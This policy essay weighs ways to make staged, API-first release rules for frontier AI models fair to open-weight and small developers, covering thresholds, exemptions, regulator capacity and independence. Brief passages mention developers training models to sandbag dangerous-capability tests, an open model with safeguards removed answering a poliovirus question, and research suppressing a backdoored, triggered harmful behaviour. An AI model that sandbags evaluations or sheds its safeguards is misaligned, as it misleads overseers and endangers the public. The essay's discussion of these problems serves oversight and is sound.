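Legislators could use a revenue or spending threshold to decide who does the paperwork, because paperwork burdens small organisations most. They could also use a capability threshold to decide which models go through staged release, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever publishes it.

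Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability thresholds give developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by running its own short screening test on every model above a low compute level. This would add to the regulator's workload, which could be a serious problem (see the section on deadlines below).

### Exempting open models

A law can also exempt open models, as the EU's AI Act does for some duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to predict how developers would respond.

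The paper's openness scale runs from 0, where the developer doesn't release the model, to 1, where everything is public and use is unrestricted. The regulator chooses a minimum score, θ, for a model to count as open. A developer whose model scores lower pays a penalty, p, which can represent the cost of duties that open developers avoid. The developer chooses how open to be. A second company, the specialist, then decides how much to invest in adapting the model to a particular use, and the two share the revenue.

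The developer prefers to open its model just enough to qualify when

p > θ × (A + δR − εR − cR)

Here A is the cost of preparing the model for open release, which rises with the model's quality, and R is the revenue from the adapted model. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ. Its reputational gain from openness is ε and the hosting cost it avoids is c, both as fractions of revenue. The developer therefore weighs the penalty against the cost of opening the model plus the income it gives up, minus the reputational gain and the hosting savings.

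For example, suppose that δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and θ is 0.5. If A and R are both $1 million, the penalty has to exceed $670,000 before the developer opens the model. If the model is five times as good and both figures are $5 million, the penalty has to exceed $3.35 million. (The example keeps δ fixed, whereas Qiu and colleagues let the two companies bargain over it.)

The same penalty can therefore lead the developer of a weak model to open it while the developer of a strong one pays and stays closed. The rule then costs the strong model's developer money without making that model more open. A heavy penalty combined with a strict definition of openness can drive a developer out of the market. A moderate rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off when the model is weak, but for stronger models it mostly moves income from the developer to the specialist.

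Their results suggest that excusing open developers from $2 million of paperwork would not persuade a leading lab to publish a model that earns billions. The exemption would mostly help developers that were going to publish anyway. An API-first stage would make open release more expensive, so some developers that would otherwise have published might stay closed.

The definition of "open" could also cause problems. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU's exemption does not cover open-source models that developers monetise, so an open developer that charged for its API during a compulsory stage might lose the exemption unless the law said otherwise.

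The model has one developer and one specialist, with no competitors, and it leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether an exemption would protect entrants from incumbents or whether the public would be safer without one. An exemption from all testing would be hard to defend on safety grounds. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The anecdote doesn't establish whether the answer would have worked.

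### Letting someone else run the service

A law that accepted rented hosting and limited the host's liability would remove most of the advantage that closed developers get from owning servers, but the rules for approving hosts could restore it. If the regulator required every host to match the monitoring and security of a large cloud company, small developers might have to hire a competitor. Approving any host that meets a published standard would be safer for competition, provided the standard required only the monitoring needed for that stage.

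A non-profit might still need public money. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the foundation's new centre, which will help expand researchers' access to computing power. But a grant of computer time doesn't pay for the staff that a public service needs. It would probably be simpler for the government to pay an inference host. Ten six-month contracts would cost $3 million to $4 million, at the earlier estimate of $300,000 to $400,000 each.

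This also avoids the risk that officials could read what people ask the model if the government hosted it. Officials would still choose who got the money, and they might prefer institutions they already knew. A fixed entitlement for any non-profit below a certain budget would leave them less discretion.

Public money could pay for testing as well, but none of these measures shortens the wait.

### Deadlines and CAISI's capacity

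A legal deadline protects developers from a slow agency, and it helps newcomers most because even an honest regulator may take longer to examine their models. But OpenAI proposes releasing models automatically when the deadline is missed, which would let untested models through whenever CAISI was overloaded, as Khan warned.

CAISI is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, though Sexton put CAISI's funding at $15 million. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress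 would still have to provide the money.

Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Even that might not be enough to meet tight deadlines. Running the tests takes relatively little computing power, she says, but the agency would have to compete with AI companies for scarce specialists and build secure systems for classified work.

Suppose that CAISI can afford two evaluation teams and each takes 30 days per model. Together they can finish about 24 evaluations a year. If the law covers 15 models a year, roughly what Kumar and Manning forecast for the moving threshold, the teams can keep up unless several companies finish models at once. If the law covers 40, CAISI falls behind by 16 models a year. With automatic release, those 16 are released untested. If they have to wait for evaluation, the last one waits about eight months.

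The agency would also decide whose model to test first. If it began with companies it knew, newcomers' models would be the most likely to still be waiting at the deadline. Releasing them automatically at that point would favour newcomers, while making them wait indefinitely would favour incumbents.

A reasonable compromise might be to limit the extension Khan suggests to a single 30-day period, followed by automatic release, and to require the agency to publish its reasons for extending. At the two rates of decline used earlier, those 30 days would account for between 5.5% and 19% of a model's lifetime value, though people could still use the model through its API. The law would also have to stop the agency from restarting the 30 days by repeatedly asking for more information. A dangerous model could still be released if the agency was far behind on its reviews, so Congress would need to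 match the agency's funding to the number of models covered.

### Exempting models that add little danger

The easiest way to meet deadlines is to cover fewer models. A law could exempt any model that is no more dangerous than models people can already download. Unlike cheaper hosting, this exemption would remove the wait for most open developers.

To make the exemption work, the regulator would publish a list of existing open-weight models with their test results in fields such as hacking and biology. A developer could release a new model immediately if it scored no higher in each field than the best listed model in that field. The fields would have to be compared separately because a model that is poor at hacking might still be the best available at biology.

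If Ergo's dangerous capabilities trailed those of the best Chinese open models, as its general capabilities did, Amazon could have published it without staging the release. Staging would apply mainly to an open model whose dangerous capabilities fell between those of the best existing open models and the best closed ones.

A developer might also train its model to do badly on the test, so evaluators would have to check whether a little further training restored the missing skill.

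The exemption would also depend on what foreign developers do. While Chinese companies publish the most capable open models, an American API-first stage would rarely apply and would prevent little harm. If they stopped publishing, the list would stop improving and the stage would apply to American developers much sooner. An annual review would give Congress a chance to respond.

### A regulator that neither companies nor politicians control

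CAISI's recent history suggests that political influence is at least as urgent a problem as industry influence. The government hired a new director in April and fired them within days, according to ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and was informally reporting to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

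Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing agency to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A developer with allies in the White House might then get a favourable decision without persuading any of the evaluators.

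Congress could give the director a fixed term, though the Supreme Court has limited its power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A duty to publish every test result within, say, 30 days would be easier to write. Officials would then find it harder to hide a result they disliked, though the duty would not stop political interference.

Evaluators outside government, as in Anthropic's framework, could provide another check. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies when a company pays the people who check it. A regulator could, for example, assign evaluators by lottery.

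The evaluators' methods need protection too. Khan accepts that AI companies have much of the necessary expertise, so she would let them contribute, but the regulator would publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Officials who came from AI companies should also follow conflict-of-interest rules and wait before returning to the industry.

Strict rules of this kind could leave the agency short of qualified people. They also would not prevent the honest bias towards hosted models described earlier, though including people who have built open-weight models on the team would help.

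### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more radical arrangement. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, and the two first put forward the idea in 2019. It has four main parts:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes.
3. Each company that the law covers must hire one of them, and follow its rules.
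4. The government audits the private regulators and keeps them competing with each other.

Hadfield and Clark think competition among regulators would encourage investment in better ways of monitoring AI, which governments are unlikely to develop themselves. It could also help small developers, because a newcomer that faced a slow or unsympathetic regulator could hire another, and a regulator might specialise in open-weight models.

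But companies might prefer whichever regulator was most lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking outcomes, which works better for common problems than for rare ones. A bank's private regulator can count fraudulent payments every month. A regulator of frontier AI might go ten years without a catastrophe whether or not it was doing a good job. The government could instead give each private regulator some models with known dangerous abilities and count how many of those abilities it found.

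The market for frontier AI might also be too small for private regulators to stay independent of their clients. There are only about five frontier developers, so a private regulator that lost Google as a client might go out of business, and that risk would give Google considerable power over it. A common fund or compulsory rotation would reduce that power, but would also weaken the competition that the proposal relies on.

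The choice of outcome could still favour closed models. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for AI services that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a private regulator could not guarantee that result after release. If governments set this kind of target for open-weight models, a choice of regulators would not help open developers much.

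### Published contacts, reasons and appeals

Open-weight developers couldn't safely base plans on their exemption from the federal framework of August 2026, because the government hadn't published its terms. A law could require the regulator to publish its criteria, a log of its meetings with developers, and the reasons for each decision. Khan points out that American agencies must normally invite public comment before changing a binding rule, and must explain the change. This process would give small developers a chance to object if a proposed test counted safeguards that only a host can provide, but OpenAI's blueprint does not mention it.

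Publication has limits. Large companies have more staff to read and respond to proposals, and readers can't tell from a meeting log whether the meeting changed anything. Some test details also have to stay secret. Khan warns that exceptions for security and trade secrets in companies' own reports could cover almost anything, and suggests that companies file complete versions with the regulator. Similarly, an independent reviewer could check the reasons the regulator keeps secret.

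Appeals would help a developer that believed the regulator had treated it unfairly, but an ordinary court case could take longer than the stage. A small technical panel that had to decide within 14 days would be more useful. Even with that limit, a developer waiting for a decision could lose 3% to 9% of a model's lifetime value under the earlier assumptions, so the panel should probably handle only decisions that extend the stage or block a release.

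The law would also have to say who may appeal. If competitors could challenge a decision to let a developer publish, a large company could use its lawyers to delay a rival. Limiting appeals to the developer would prevent that, but members of the public would have no way to challenge a release they thought dangerous.

### An expiry date

If the law had an expiry date, the companies that benefit from staged release would probably be better organised than their opponents when renewal came up. Legislators should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify renewal.

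The number of dangerous models caught would not be enough to judge whether the stage is worth having. In the earlier example, 2% of models would lead to severe harm if published, and the stage detected a quarter of them. If the law covered 15 models a year, or 45 in three years, the stage would have about an 80% chance of catching no dangerous models in that time, even though it is worth having in the example.

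Congress could learn more from the deliberate misuse tests suggested earlier. It could compare their results with the length of the waits, the number of open developers that had stopped publishing, and how people had used delayed models. A fixed expiry date is also risky because the law might lapse during an unrelated dispute just as more dangerous models arrived.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

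The measures so far reduce burdens on small developers. Another approach is to ask more of incumbents. Leading AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them legally when they cooperate on security threats such as the theft or distillation of their models. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed giving this protection only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

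A release schedule would help startups that now depend on a closed developer's API or on Chinese open-weight models. American open releases are mostly voluntary and irregular, so companies can't plan around them. With a schedule, a startup could design a product knowing roughly when a new model would become available.

Whether the companies would accept depends on how much they need the protection. Just Security reports that their lawyers often discourage cooperation because of antitrust risk, and that federal agencies withdrew guidance on the subject in late 2024. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already work together on safety more than the debate suggests. If he is right, they have less reason to give away valuable models in return for protection.

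The contract would also have to define "capable". A company could meet a vague requirement with a model two years behind its best. Requiring a model no more than a year behind would be much more useful to startups, but the company would be less likely to agree to it.

The safe harbour could itself harm competition. Companies cooperating against distillation might agree on restrictions that also stop small developers from training on a model's answers for legitimate purposes. Free models from rich companies could take users away from smaller open-weight developers, while helping startups that build on open weights. The institute's plan therefore addresses closed developers' power over their customers better than it protects their open-weight rivals.

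### Compulsory small versions

In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose requiring every frontier lab to publish a small version of each model it releases. The small version would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original and use the same training data. The lab would train it further on the original's answers and publish it under a permissive licence within one to three months of the original's release.

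The small version of a one-trillion-parameter model would have between 5 billion and 50 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter version would cost an estimated $93,000, three-quarters of it for the initial training. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a 50-billion-parameter version would cost a little under $600,000, which is still a negligible sum for a frontier lab.

The main purpose is to let outside researchers study models like those closed labs sell. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, researchers learned how to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then transferred the method to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. This reduced how often the trigger produced the behaviour from almost every time to less than 5% of the time.

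That is promising, but the larger model in this experiment had at most six times as many parameters as the smaller one. Under the mandate, it would have 20 to 200 times as many. Methods that work on a small version might not work on the original, especially if a dangerous ability appears only in the original.

The small versions would do less for competition. Upadhyay and colleagues intend them to be too weak to replace the original commercially, which makes the idea more acceptable to the labs but preserves their commercial lead. A startup might still find a small version useful for simple tasks. Unlike most proposals here, the rule would place some burden on closed developers and very little on open ones. The labs would still have to check each small version for danger before publishing it.

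### The advantages each feature leaves in place

| Feature | Advantage it reduces | Advantage it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or spending threshold | Fixed compliance costs that weigh most on small developers | Large open-weight firms still wait while closed rivals sell |
| Moving compute threshold | Coverage of smaller developers as chips get cheaper | Costs and waiting for developers still covered |
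| Exemption for open models from paperwork | Documentation costs | Closed labs still earn more by staying closed |
| Rented hosting | Ownership of servers and monitoring systems | The wait, and large clouds' bargaining power |
| Public money for hosting and testing | Cash costs for non-profits | The wait |
| Deadline with one short extension | Faster reviews for developers the agency knows | The normal length of the stage |
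| Exemption for models no more dangerous than existing downloads | The wait, for most open models | The wait for the first open model with a new dangerous skill |
| Independent evaluators | Companies' influence over results | Expertise that comes mostly from closed labs |
| Competing private regulators | Dependence on one slow agency | Large clients' power over the firms they hire |
| Published criteria, contacts and reasons | Private knowledge of the rules | More staff to respond to proposals |
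| Quick appeals | Unexplained delays for newcomers | Better lawyers |
| Expiry date | Permanent gains from a successful lobbying campaign | Gains made before the law expires |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Startups' dependence on closed APIs | Rich companies' ability to undercut small open developers |
| Compulsory small open versions | Closed labs' control over who can study their models | Their commercial lead |
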